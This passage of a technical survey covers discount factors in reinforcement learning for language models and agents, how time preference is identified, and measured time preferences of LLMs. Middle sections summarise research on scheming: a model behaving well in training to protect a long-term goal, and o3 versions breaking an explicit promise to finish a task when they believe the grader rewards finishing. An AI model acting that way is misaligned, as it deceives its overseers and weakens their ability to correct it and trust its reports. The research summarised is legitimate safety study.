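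Other work suggests why models can often use fewer tokens without losing accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several methods of length control on mathematics and coding, and found that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length. However, the accuracy of the model's most common answer kept improving with length even where the accuracy of single answers levelled off or fell. A user who samples many answers and takes the most common one could therefore lose more accuracy from shorter reasoning than a user who reads only one.

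### A separate γ for each reward

Discounting had a very different effect in Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with PPO on mathematics problems, after first teaching it to imitate long reasoning by another model. It received a reward for correctness at the end and a small penalty wherever it repeated itself. Each reward m had its own discount factor, γ_m, in the advantage:

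A_t = Σ_l Σ_m γ_m^l r_{m,t+l} − V(s_t)

They expected the repetition penalty to work well with a low γ, which concentrates the penalty on tokens close to the repetition. The table gives accuracy in per cent on four tests.

| γ for correctness | γ for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
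| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

A slightly lower γ for repetition helped on three of the four tests. But lowering γ for correctness to 0.99 left the model worse on every test than it was before reinforcement learning. The model also switched approaches more often. In a sample about the equation p(p(x)) = x, it considered fixed points, then whether p is invertible, then the roots of p(p(x)) − x, and pursued none of them. Yeo and colleagues call this "short-term thinking". They suggest that only the tokens just before a correct answer received much reward, so the model undervalued the intermediate steps that led to it.

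This result differs from Ayoub and colleagues' partly because the two papers apply γ differently. Ayoub and colleagues' method gives every token of a correct response the same factor, γ^K, so long answers are worth less as a whole. The policy gradient theorem also gives each token this factor, because at token t the outer weight γ^t times the discounted return γ^(K−t) is γ^K. Yeo and colleagues' PPO formula, like most implementations, omits the outer weight, so a token's credit depends on its distance from the end. At γ = 0.999, a token 3,000 places before the end gets 5% of the credit of the last one, which makes early reasoning hard to learn.

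The rewards in Yeo and colleagues' experiment also complicate the comparison. As answers got longer, the reward for a correct one fell from 2 to 1 and the penalty for a wrong one fell from 10 to 0. Discounting shrinks distant penalties as well as distant rewards, so it can favour delay when the model is likely to fail. Lowering γ therefore did not simply encourage brevity.

### Agents that act over many turns

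A language model can also work as an agent that searches the web, runs code or operates a shop's website over many turns. Designers can then apply γ once per turn instead of once per token, so the same value of γ discounts later rewards much less. If a turn takes 500 tokens, γ = 0.95 per turn is equivalent to about 0.9999 per token.

*GEM* (2025), which introduces a set of training environments for such agents, tested γ on a number-guessing game. Qwen3 1.7B had to find a number from 1 to 50 and was told after each guess whether the number was larger or smaller. Lower values of γ led to fewer turns and pushed the model towards binary search, the best strategy. *GEM* treats this incentive to finish quickly as incompatible with GRPO and uses a simpler policy-gradient method. Ayoub and colleagues' reward shows, however, that a designer can discount the score of a whole response before GRPO uses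 it.

Discounting hurt performance in *ProCredit* (2026), which studies how to assign credit to the turns of an agent's work. The paper attributes this to a "length tax". Suppose the agent inserts an extra turn that earns no reward itself, and let D be the discounted value, at some earlier turn, of the rewards that follow the insertion. The extra turn multiplies D by γ, so the earlier turn's return falls by (1−γ)D. At γ = 0.95, one extra turn reduces D by 5%, and ten reduce it by about 40%. The agents trained at 0.95 took fewer turns, and their performance fell mainly on medium and hard tasks.

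In the guessing game, a strategy that needs fewer guesses is better, but on a hard task in *ProCredit*, an extra turn may provide information that the agent needs to succeed.

Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Definition*, also found that higher discount factors generally worked better. Their method merges identical situations from different attempts into a graph and calculates the value of each situation by dynamic programming. They tested it on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with up to 50 steps, and WebShop, an online shopping task with up to 15 steps.

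| γ per turn | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.9 | 96.1 | 79.2 |
| 0.95 | 96.4 | 78.1 |
| 0.97 | 96.9 | 80.5 |
| 0.99 | 96.9 | 81.0 |

The differences on ALFWorld are small, even though a reward 50 steps away has almost no weight at γ = 0.8. One probable reason is that the method rescales the advantages of the actions taken in each situation, which restores differences that discounting has shrunk. Yao and colleagues did not test γ = 1, and their guarantee that the value calculation converges requires γ below 1.

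### Impatience or brevity

A discount on tokens measures delay by the length of the text, not by how much time passes in the world it describes. Suppose a user asks for financial advice, and the model can recommend an investment that pays off next week or one that pays off in 30 years. If the answers are equally long and the grader scores them equally, they have the same return at every γ. The discount directly rewards only brevity, and Ayoub and colleagues interpret it as a small penalty per token.

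The "short-term thinking" in Yeo and colleagues' experiment looks more like impatience, since the model gave up on approaches that did not succeed immediately. But a model that had received almost no credit for early steps would behave the same way without preferring early rewards. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by giving the model a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later, after making sure it had learned the value of both.

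Discounting is more likely to make an agent impatient when γ applies to its turns, because training can then favour a fast plan over a slower but more reliable one, as in robot tasks that reward only success. An agent that learned this preference would be impatient about turns, but nothing in its training would lead it to apply the same rate to days or years, or to a choice between sums of money that a user describes in a prompt.

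## Whether a trained agent keeps the discount factor it was trained with

An agent trained with γ = 0.95 per turn may hurry through its turns, but it does not follow that the agent itself values the next turn at 95% of this one. "The agent's discount factor" can mean four different things:

- the γ in the written objective
- the γ built into a learned value function
- the trade-offs between early and late rewards that the policy shows in its choices
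- the time span of any goals the system has, meaning how far ahead the outcomes it tries to bring about lie

Suppose Q-learning with γ = 0.9 has learned to go right in the two-loop task. The number 0.9 is in the code and, indirectly, in the learned values. The right loop gives no reward until its last step, so the value of each state is 0.9 times the value of the next: 3.20, 3.56, 3.96, 4.40 and 4.88. Anyone who knows where the rewards are can recover γ by division. They couldn't recover it from the policy, which is to go right in state 0 whether the agent was trained at γ = 0.9 or 0.99. The learned table contains only one real decision, so the agent hardly has goals that could include a discount factor.

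A policy can also run without its value function. PPO trains a policy network and a value network, but only the policy network chooses actions. A developer can delete the value network after training, and γ then appears nowhere in the remaining calculations. A Q-learning agent still needs its learned values because it chooses actions by comparing them, but changing γ in its settings file has no effect unless training resumes. An agent that plans while it acts can still use γ after training. MuZero, for example, discounts the rewards it predicts during its search, so a new γ could change its choices immediately.

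### What a choice reveals about γ

For most trained agents, researchers have to infer time preference from behaviour. If an agent goes right, they can conclude only that its γ is above about 0.84, and only by assuming that it discounts exponentially and values the two rewards at 1 and 2. If it values the right-hand reward at 20, it will go right with any γ above about 0.47. An agent that maximises average reward, and has no γ, also goes right. Pitis's result on optimal policies, described earlier, shows that the problem is general, because for any constant γ below 1, some reward function makes the same policy optimal.

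An experimenter could try to narrow the range of possible γ by raising the left-hand reward until the agent switches. If it switched at 1.31, which is 2 × 0.9⁴, its γ would be 0.9. This works with people because the experimenter can tell them the new amounts. A fixed policy in the two-loop task never receives the amounts as input, so it would keep going right even if the left loop's reward were raised to 1,000. Retraining it for each new reward would measure the learning algorithm rather than the agent. The method needs an agent that takes the amounts as input and has learned to respond to them, as a language model can when the amounts are in its prompt.

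An agent's expectations can also make it look impatient. As the earlier section on hazards showed, an agent that does not discount may go left if it expects to be cut off. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar effect on attitudes to risk. Its agents maximise a plain sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps, but have to stop if a budget runs out. In one example, an AI assistant has one answer left to give and a budget of 10, which stands for the user's remaining goodwill. A moderate answer has an expected reward of 7 and a very detailed one 4.5, because the detailed answer has a 5% chance of losing 100. But the assistant can lose only the 10 it has, which raises the value of the moderate answer to 8 and the detailed one to 9, so it gives the detailed answer. An observer might conclude that the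 designer had given it a taste for risk, which the written objective does not contain.

### Why economists cannot read γ off choices

Economists face the same problem when they study people and firms. They usually use a dynamic discrete choice model, in which an agent repeatedly picks an option, gets a utility that depends on the option and the current state plus a random term, and moves to a new state. The observer sees the states and the choices. John Rust in 1994 and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002 showed that these data cannot identify the discount factor without further assumptions. Abbring and Daljord explain in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) that for every discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1, some set of utilities reproduces the choices exactly.

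A small invented example shows how. A pianist practises on 80% of the days that follow a day of practice, and on 50% of the days that follow a day off. Let the utility of not practising be 0. Under the model's standard assumption about the random term, the log-odds of practising are

ln[p/(1−p)] = u + γD

where p is the probability of practising, u is the utility of practising today, and D is how much better it is to begin tomorrow having practised. The choice data fix D at ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. They also fix the left-hand side, at 0 after a day off and 1.39 after a day of practice. Any γ then gives a value for u:

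| Assumed γ | Utility of practising after a day off | Utility of practising after a day of practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | −0.46 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | −0.82 | 0.56 |

Two accounts fit the pianist's behavior perfectly. At γ = 0, the pianist ignores future rewards and enjoys playing more when in practice. At γ = 0.9, the pianist dislikes starting again after a day off but does it as an investment. More data of the same kind would not show which account is right. Abbring and Daljord note that researchers therefore usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value, such as 0.95.

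The alternative is to find something that changes the future without changing present utility, such as the expected resale price of a textbook, which doesn't affect how useful the book is now. Buyers who respond strongly to it must be giving the future some weight. Economists call the assumption that present utility doesn't change an exclusion restriction. In the version that Magnac and Thesmar used, γ is a ratio. If a change in circumstances raises the relevant future value of an option by 1 and its log-odds by 0.9, then γ is 0.9. But Abbring and Daljord point out that this version requires a quantity that mixes present utility with later values to stay constant, and few real situations clearly meet that requirement. If only present utility stays constant, the equation for γ can have several solutions, although it has only one in some kinds of problem, such as deciding when to stop an activity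 for good. And if the observer doesn't know how the random term is distributed, every γ may again be possible.

Other assumptions can also help identify γ. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) shows that knowing the general shape of the utilities, such as that they rise with some variable or flatten out, can identify γ even when the utilities themselves remain uncertain. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) uses a known final date. How choices change as that date approaches identifies both the discount factor and any extra weight on the present, provided the agent foresees its own later preferences.

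Unlike economists, AI developers can put the same agent in the same state thousands of times, and they know the training reward. But that reward can stand in for the agent's unknown utilities only if the agent values it, which is in doubt.

### Inferring what an agent wants when its discounting is unknown

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes a discount function and infers the reward from behaviour. If the assumed discount function is wrong, the inferred reward can be badly wrong too.

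Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of an agent with the hyperbolic weights 1/(1+t). Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and enjoying the results a step later has a reward of 30. Before the agent buys, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it buys. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it leaves without exercising. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would have to conclude that the agent likes buying memberships, since an exponential agent would not otherwise buy one that it was not going to use. A hyperbolic agent that foresaw its change of mind would never buy, so it would look the same as an agent with no interest in fitness.

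Skalse and Abate prove that for agents with non-exponential discounting, inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot infer enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. A better algorithm or more data would not solve this, because the agent's behaviour does not contain enough information. A longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the model became more accurate.

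### A γ of 0 that did not produce short-sighted behaviour

The γ in the learning algorithm can also be a poor guide to how far-sighted the behaviour will look. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past self. Its reward depends on its present action and its previous one:

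| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, so it increases the discounted return only if γ is above 1/2. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect, even though it then gets −1/2 per step instead of the 0 it would get by always cooperating. Krueger and colleagues wanted it to defect because they were looking for ways to build systems with no incentive to shape their own future inputs, such as a news recommender that doesn't change its readers' tastes to make them easier to predict.

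They trained agents in four ways, all with γ = 0 in the basic learning algorithm:

| Training set-up | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method | Almost always defected |
| REINFORCE with population-based training | Often cooperated, if the population was large and the selection interval short |
| REINFORCE with a second REINFORCE loop around it | Cooperated when the outer loop added up rewards over more than one step |
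| Q-learning | Mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs |

Population-based training runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. This selection can favour cooperators because it happens after some of the later rewards have arrived. In the set-up with a second REINFORCE loop, cooperation disappeared when the outer loop counted only one step, which isolates the later rewards as the cause.

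Population-based training produced cooperation even when selection happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so it tends to be in the better row of the table. In their example, one of five cooperating agents switches to defection. It gets 1/2, the highest reward, and the algorithm copies it. On the next step, the original defector gets −1/2, the lowest reward, and the algorithm overwrites it.

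The same correlation explains the Q-learning result. If the previous action were random, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2. But the agent repeats its preferred action most of the time and cannot observe its previous action. An agent that usually cooperates therefore gets rewards near 0 for cooperating, while one that usually defects gets rewards near −1/2 for defecting. In the cooperative runs, the estimates for both actions stayed close to −0.07, and the agent went on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It was not looking ahead at all. Cooperating was a sign that the agent was already in a good state, and it learned to value cooperating as if that action had produced the state. Q-learning also needed to start with an artificial memory of a bad reward for defecting, and without such a start it always learned to defect.

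The researchers' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner gets the benefit of its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain REINFORCE, although cooperation still sometimes reached 20% with ten learners and selection at every step. Context swapping did not help in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed the readers' interests more.

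Outer loops are common. A designer who tries several values of γ and keeps the agent with the best undiscounted score is running one by hand, and Agent57's bandit and Xu and colleagues' meta-gradients automate this. But the pressure towards longer horizons need not be strong. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, Carlsmith judges that selection by researchers will generally be weak compared with the direct updates of gradient descent.

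### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith uses the results of Krueger and colleagues to distinguish two kinds of episode. The intuitive episode is whatever unit the designer calls an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivised episode is the span of time over which training actively penalises the model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training lasts from January to July, the incentivised episode may be much shorter than six months, but it cannot be longer, because no update can depend on anything that happens after training ends.

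The episode a designer specifies can differ from the incentivised episode, which is the period over which training actually gives the agent a reason to optimise. In Carlsmith's example, an agent can take a reward of 1 for itself each day or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent, and the designer calls each day an episode. If the training method leads the agent to give the reward away, the incentivised episode is longer than a day. In standard language model training, the model's internal processing at one token also affects its predictions of later tokens, and training rewards it for helping with those too. The incentivised episode is therefore longer than one token, even if someone calls each token's prediction an episode.

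γ changes the weights inside the incentivised episode, and Carlsmith's definition does not capture this gradation. A consequence far beyond the effective horizon can be formally inside the episode and still have almost no influence on training.

The boundary is also unclear when a supervisor predicts the future. Suppose a manager rewards an AI today for decisions that seem likely to raise profits in three years. The reward depends on the manager's forecast, not on the profits, so Carlsmith counts three-year profit as outside the episode. But with perfect forecasts, the updates would be the same as if the manager had waited to see the profits. When Carlsmith published this part of the study online, one reader called the concept of the incentivised episode confused and argued that some conclusions drawn from it were invalid.

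### Goals that reach beyond the episode

The value of γ does not determine whether a model might care about outcomes after the incentivised episode, because that depends on the model's goals. The main argument that it might care is that goals do not come with time limits. A model that has five minutes for each mathematics problem could learn the goal "solve this problem", which includes no five-minute limit. Evolution is a loose precedent, since it never selected people for effects a trillion years away, yet some people care about them.

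The main argument against expecting goals that extend beyond the episode is that training does not directly reward them and penalises them whenever they reduce reward within the episode. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to work on a mathematics problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. The model would score badly, and training would discourage the behaviour. Developers can also create such conflicts deliberately. If a model has learned to collect gold coins, they can offer it more coins later in return for fewer now, and train it not to accept. This is a good defence unless the model knows it is in training, in which case it might refuse the offer to keep its long-term goal intact.

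The penalty also applies only when the goals conflict. If no training task offers a choice between coins now and coins after the episode, "collect coins in this episode" and "collect coins forever" earn the same reward, so something other than reward must determine which goal the agent learns.

Models may not measure time as people do. A simulated agent may measure it in steps, and a language model in tokens. A limit of 100 clicks in training does not correspond to any particular number of hours in the outside world. Carlsmith thinks this makes long-term goals somewhat more likely, because a limit learned in clicks or tokens may extend past the end of the episode in calendar time.

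Longer episodes could have a similar effect. Carlsmith suggests that a model trained on month-long tasks would get more practice at reasoning about distant consequences, which could make a long-term goal easier to form, but he admits that part of this view is only an intuition. But training on short tasks would not necessarily leave a model unable to pursue a distant goal. Kim (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, found that models trained on shortened versions of tasks did better on longer versions afterwards, though this is evidence about models' abilities rather than their goals.

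Training might also directly extend the time span of a model's goals. If a model with a long-term goal would behave well in training to protect that goal, gradient descent could favour this change. But gradient descent moves in small steps, each of which has to improve the reward, and Carlsmith doubts that a slightly longer time span would do so. He compares the difficulty to turning someone who mainly wants to spend time with family into a person devoted to the far future by slightly adjusting the connections in their brain.

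### When γ would become the agent's own

A trained agent's goals could concern things other than reward, whereas γ applies only to reward. In a well-known example, an agent received a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. The discount on the coin's reward helped shape this behaviour, but we can't infer from it how the agent would weigh running right today against running right tomorrow.

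Training can change a model's patience without any discount. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which a trait that the reward function did not include became more common because it tended to occur with high-reward actions, and became rarer when the correlation was negative. If careful, slow plans usually score better, a preference for them could become more common in the same way at γ = 1.

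γ would carry over most directly to an agent that wants the discounted return itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from an AI safety organisation, calls this a return-on-the-action seeker, because at every step it cares only about the return from that step on. With γ = 0.95 per turn, it would take a reward of 1 now over 1.5 in ten turns, which is worth about 0.90 to it. An agent that wanted the largest total would wait. In standard language-model training, where every token has the same return, a return-on-the-action seeker would behave exactly like an agent that wanted the reward for the whole episode, and neither would be impatient within the episode.

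Redwood Research considers such agents plausible but far from certain, and less likely if each action is a single token. It is also unclear what they would do after training, when there may be no reward to seek. An agent that thought of its whole deployment as one episode would have a much longer time horizon than its training suggests. The essay also argues that an agent that reflects on what it wants may replace short-term goals with long-term ones, because an agent that cares only about the current reward has little reason to preserve that goal. This argument concerns future systems and is not an experimental result.

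There is now some evidence that training can make models follow what they believe earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. They then gave each model a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

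| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly sided with the grader on style, such as the choice of quotation marks, though the strength of the trend varied. Since the two copies of each version differed only in what they had learned from the documents, the gap is good evidence that beliefs about the grader caused the behaviour.

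The test by Højmark and colleagues does not reveal the time span of the models' goals. They point out that a model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The test cannot distinguish these motives, yet a model that seeks only approval might have no goals beyond the current task, while one that protects another goal could be planning far beyond it. The documents varied what the grader rewarded, but not when. A similar experiment could teach one copy of a model that the grader gives less credit for late success and another that timing does not matter, then offer both a choice between a quick result and a better, slower one.

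## Measured time preferences of language models

Language models can read the amounts offered in a prompt, so researchers have asked them to choose between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later, as psychologists and economists do with people.

### From choices to a discount rate

These tests usually assume hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + kD) on an amount that arrives after D days. For example, $31 today and $85 in seven days are worth the same when k = (85/31 − 1)/7, or about 0.25 per day. Someone who chooses to wait has a k below this value, and someone who takes the $31 has a k above it.

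The Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues used in a 1999 study of heroin users, has 27 such questions with different break-even rates. To score it, a researcher tries values of k between neighbouring break-even rates and keeps the one that is consistent with the most answers.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues gave this questionnaire to two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026). They prompted each model to answer as either a 35-year-old with a stable job or a heroin user in treatment. They also report rates for Gemini and Claude.

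| Respondent | k per day | Answers that fit k | Value today of $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in treatment for heroin use | 0.025 | 94% | $57 |
| People in the comparison group | 0.013 | 96% | $72 |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin user | 0.0041 | 85% | $89 |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin user | 0.0025 | 89% | $93 |
| Qwen3-4B with a stable job | 0.0025 | 89% | $93 |
| Qwen3-8B with a stable job | 0.0016 | 93% | $95 |
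| Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 93% | $95 |

Every model's rate was below 0.005. At a rate of 0.005, the $100 would be worth $87. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that the models' rates were 3 to 8 times lower than the human rate, but the factor of 3 comes from a model playing a heroin user. With the ordinary persona, the range is 5 to 8.

The models' measured discount rates are lower than typical human rates but higher than a finance textbook would recommend. At an interest rate of 5% a year, $100 in 30 days is worth $99.60 today, so a model that followed the textbook would have a k of about 0.00014.

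### The same model with a different method

If a model's answers came from one stable k, a different method of measuring k should give a similar value. Rios-Sialer and colleagues kept the immediate amount and the delay from each question and varied the later amount, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model switched its answer. For Qwen3-4B with the ordinary persona, the questionnaire gave a k of 0.0025, but the median k at the switch was 0.018 and the highest was 0.657. By the median, the model was slightly less patient than the human comparison group.

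Asking the models to reason briefly before answering had opposite effects in the two sizes:

| Model, ordinary persona | Questions with a flip, direct answer | Questions with a flip, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26 of 27 | 10 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 27 | 12 of 27 |

When the smaller model reasoned, it tended to focus on the immediate money. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, explaining that the $31 was available immediately. The larger model became more easily swayed by larger offers. When it reasoned as a heroin user, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, often mentioning recovery and self-control, although real heroin users are less patient than other people. In one case, it chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately.

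The written reasoning did not always explain the answer. Qwen3-4B in the heroin persona chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days. When the delayed amount was $925, it wrote nearly identical reasoning, again in favor of taking the money now, but chose to wait.

### Investments with a deadline

Questions about patience have no correct answer, but adding a deadline can give them one. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between an investment that pays $20,000 in six months and one that pays a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. The 960 prompts varied the deadline, the larger sum, the order and labels of the options, and the description of the situation. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the six-month investment pays in time. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year investment.

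| Deadline | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 53% | 92% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

The first column shows the study's main model, a later version of Qwen3-4B that answers without a reasoning phase. It failed only at the three middle deadlines, which account for 288 of the 960 prompts. The rate is about half because the model nearly always took whichever option was listed first, not because it was undecided. Swapping the order changed its answer in at least 94% of cases. The size of the later reward made almost no difference.

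Only models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were 95% to 100% correct on these deadlines. The paper attributes the Claude models' success to the rule "under ten years means short-term" rather than reasoning about when each investment pays. But correct reasoning would also produce a sudden switch at ten years, so the switch is not evidence that the models used the rule. Better evidence for the rule is that the smaller Claude models became sensitive to order at 20 and 50 years, when both investments pay in time and the larger one is clearly better.

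The order of the options also mattered when the prompt gave no deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year investment 100% of the time when it came second and 23% when it came first, so its average of 62% is mostly an effect of position rather than a sign of a moderate preference for the long term. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year investment at least 92% of the time in either order. This need not show unusual patience, because turning $20,000 at six months into $100,000 at ten years takes a return of about 18% a year, which few other investments offer.

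### Asking a model to be more patient

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can adopt a user's time preference when told what it is. They tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek's chat and reasoning models, and versions of Llama, Gemini and Qwen. Each model saw eight questions at once, each offering a choice between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 in the last. The model had to return the number of the first question at which it would wait.

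The researchers converted each answer into a discount factor and compared the averages under instructions to be future-oriented and present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came close to the largest possible difference of 0.33. These two also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient in an imagined disaster. No model's answers varied systematically with whether the user lived in Iran, the United States or Europe. Grok-3 and Gemma gave identical answers in every trial, while the smaller Llama model's answers were scattered.

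GPT-4o discounted more, rather than less, when told to be future-oriented. Mazyaki and colleagues take this as a misunderstanding of time orientation, but the response format could also explain it. A more patient respondent switches earlier and so must give a smaller number. A model that associated "future-oriented" with a higher number would appear impatient even if it understood the instruction. The stakes were a few cents, so the results are also hard to generalise to a mortgage or a pension.

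### Results from other tests

Other studies disagree about how patient models are, and several found no consistent rate to report:

- *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated notably large discount rates for GPT, which was more patient in languages whose grammar marks the future weakly. Earlier studies had found the same language pattern in people.
- *LLM economicus?* (2024) offered models up to $1,000 now or $1,000 after delays of one month to 50 years, and judged their time discounting much more irrational than rational.
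- *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely. The main analysis left out models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve.
- *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found the models at the patient end. Four of them, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, had discount factors above 1, which would mean that a payment gains value by arriving later.
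- *EconEvals* (2025) asked models to choose for a user between $100 now and more later, repeating each question 20 times with the order reversed in half. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's choices implied a lower interest rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and were more consistent.
- *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that in most models, including several reasoning versions, the willingness to wait did not change with the delay and the premium as consistent discounting requires.

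Newer models may be more patient and more consistent than older ones, judging by the two Claude versions. But the studies used different amounts, delays and prompts, so their discount rates cannot be compared directly. Dropping inconsistent models before fitting a curve also makes discounting look more orderly than it is.

### Shifting choices from inside the model

Steering can also change a model's patience without changing the prompt. As a model processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers average the activations for long-term answers, subtract the average for short-term answers, and add the difference to the activations while the model runs.

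Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered their main model toward long-term answers. The strongest setting they report multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, on a measure averaged over the words of each answer. When asked how a team should handle a major challenge, the steered model emphasised resilience and shared purpose. Steering in the opposite direction produced advice about deadlines and immediate communication. At a slightly higher strength, the text became incoherent.

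*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Mráz and Shenk, 2026) tested whether a direction in a model's activations that separates short-term from long-term answers also affects choices about money. The direction was derived from ordinary answers, such as what a project can deliver in 30 days and where it should be in ten years. Mráz and Shenk asked Qwen3-32B whether a user should take one sum now or another after a delay of between one hour and ten years. On average, the later sum had to be 2.67 times the immediate one for the model to recommend waiting. Steering towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. Steering along random directions at the same strength had smaller effects and did not consistently raise or lower the ratio.

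The transfer to money makes it unlikely that the direction represents only the wording of the training examples. The direction may still mix patience with related qualities, since long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent. Steering also required large changes to the activations, up to about two-thirds of the activations' normal size. Mráz and Shenk did not compare steering with telling the model to think long-term.

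### Where the answers come from

A model could learn its time preferences from human writing, later training, or both. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on the effect of later training. The study compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to be assistants or to reason, using transcripts of experiments with about 208,000 people. The base models predicted people's responses better in almost every comparison, and the gap was larger in newer generations, though the average effects were small. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human biases from text and that training for correct answers then overwrites some of them. This would fit the finding that recent assistants are more patient than people, but the study reports no separate result for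 time preference and does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Two studies of risk show that further training can change economic choices. In *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024), a model fine-tuned to be helpful, harmless and honest invested about a sixth to a quarter as much as its base model, even when both were told to love risk. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards a target risk aversion of 0.0045 on the paper's scale, then measured 0.00456 on new questions. A developer could presumably set a time preference in the same way.

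None of these results reveals the γ used in training. The dollars are words in a prompt, and the model receives no reward for choosing well. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) found in laboratory, field and online studies that people make the same choices with imaginary money as with real money. Researchers can check this in people because people also make real choices about money, but they can't run a paid version of the test on a language model, which has no money to spend.

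The usual γ of 1 also fails to predict the answers. A model that applied it to dollars and days would value $100 in 30 days at $100, giving a k of zero, but every model's answers to the questionnaire gave a positive k. A γ slightly below 1 would not explain these positive values either, because it discounts per token, not per day. To test the effect of γ directly, researchers could train copies of one model with different discount factors and ask each copy the same money questions before and after training.

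### Why the answers matter for advice and action

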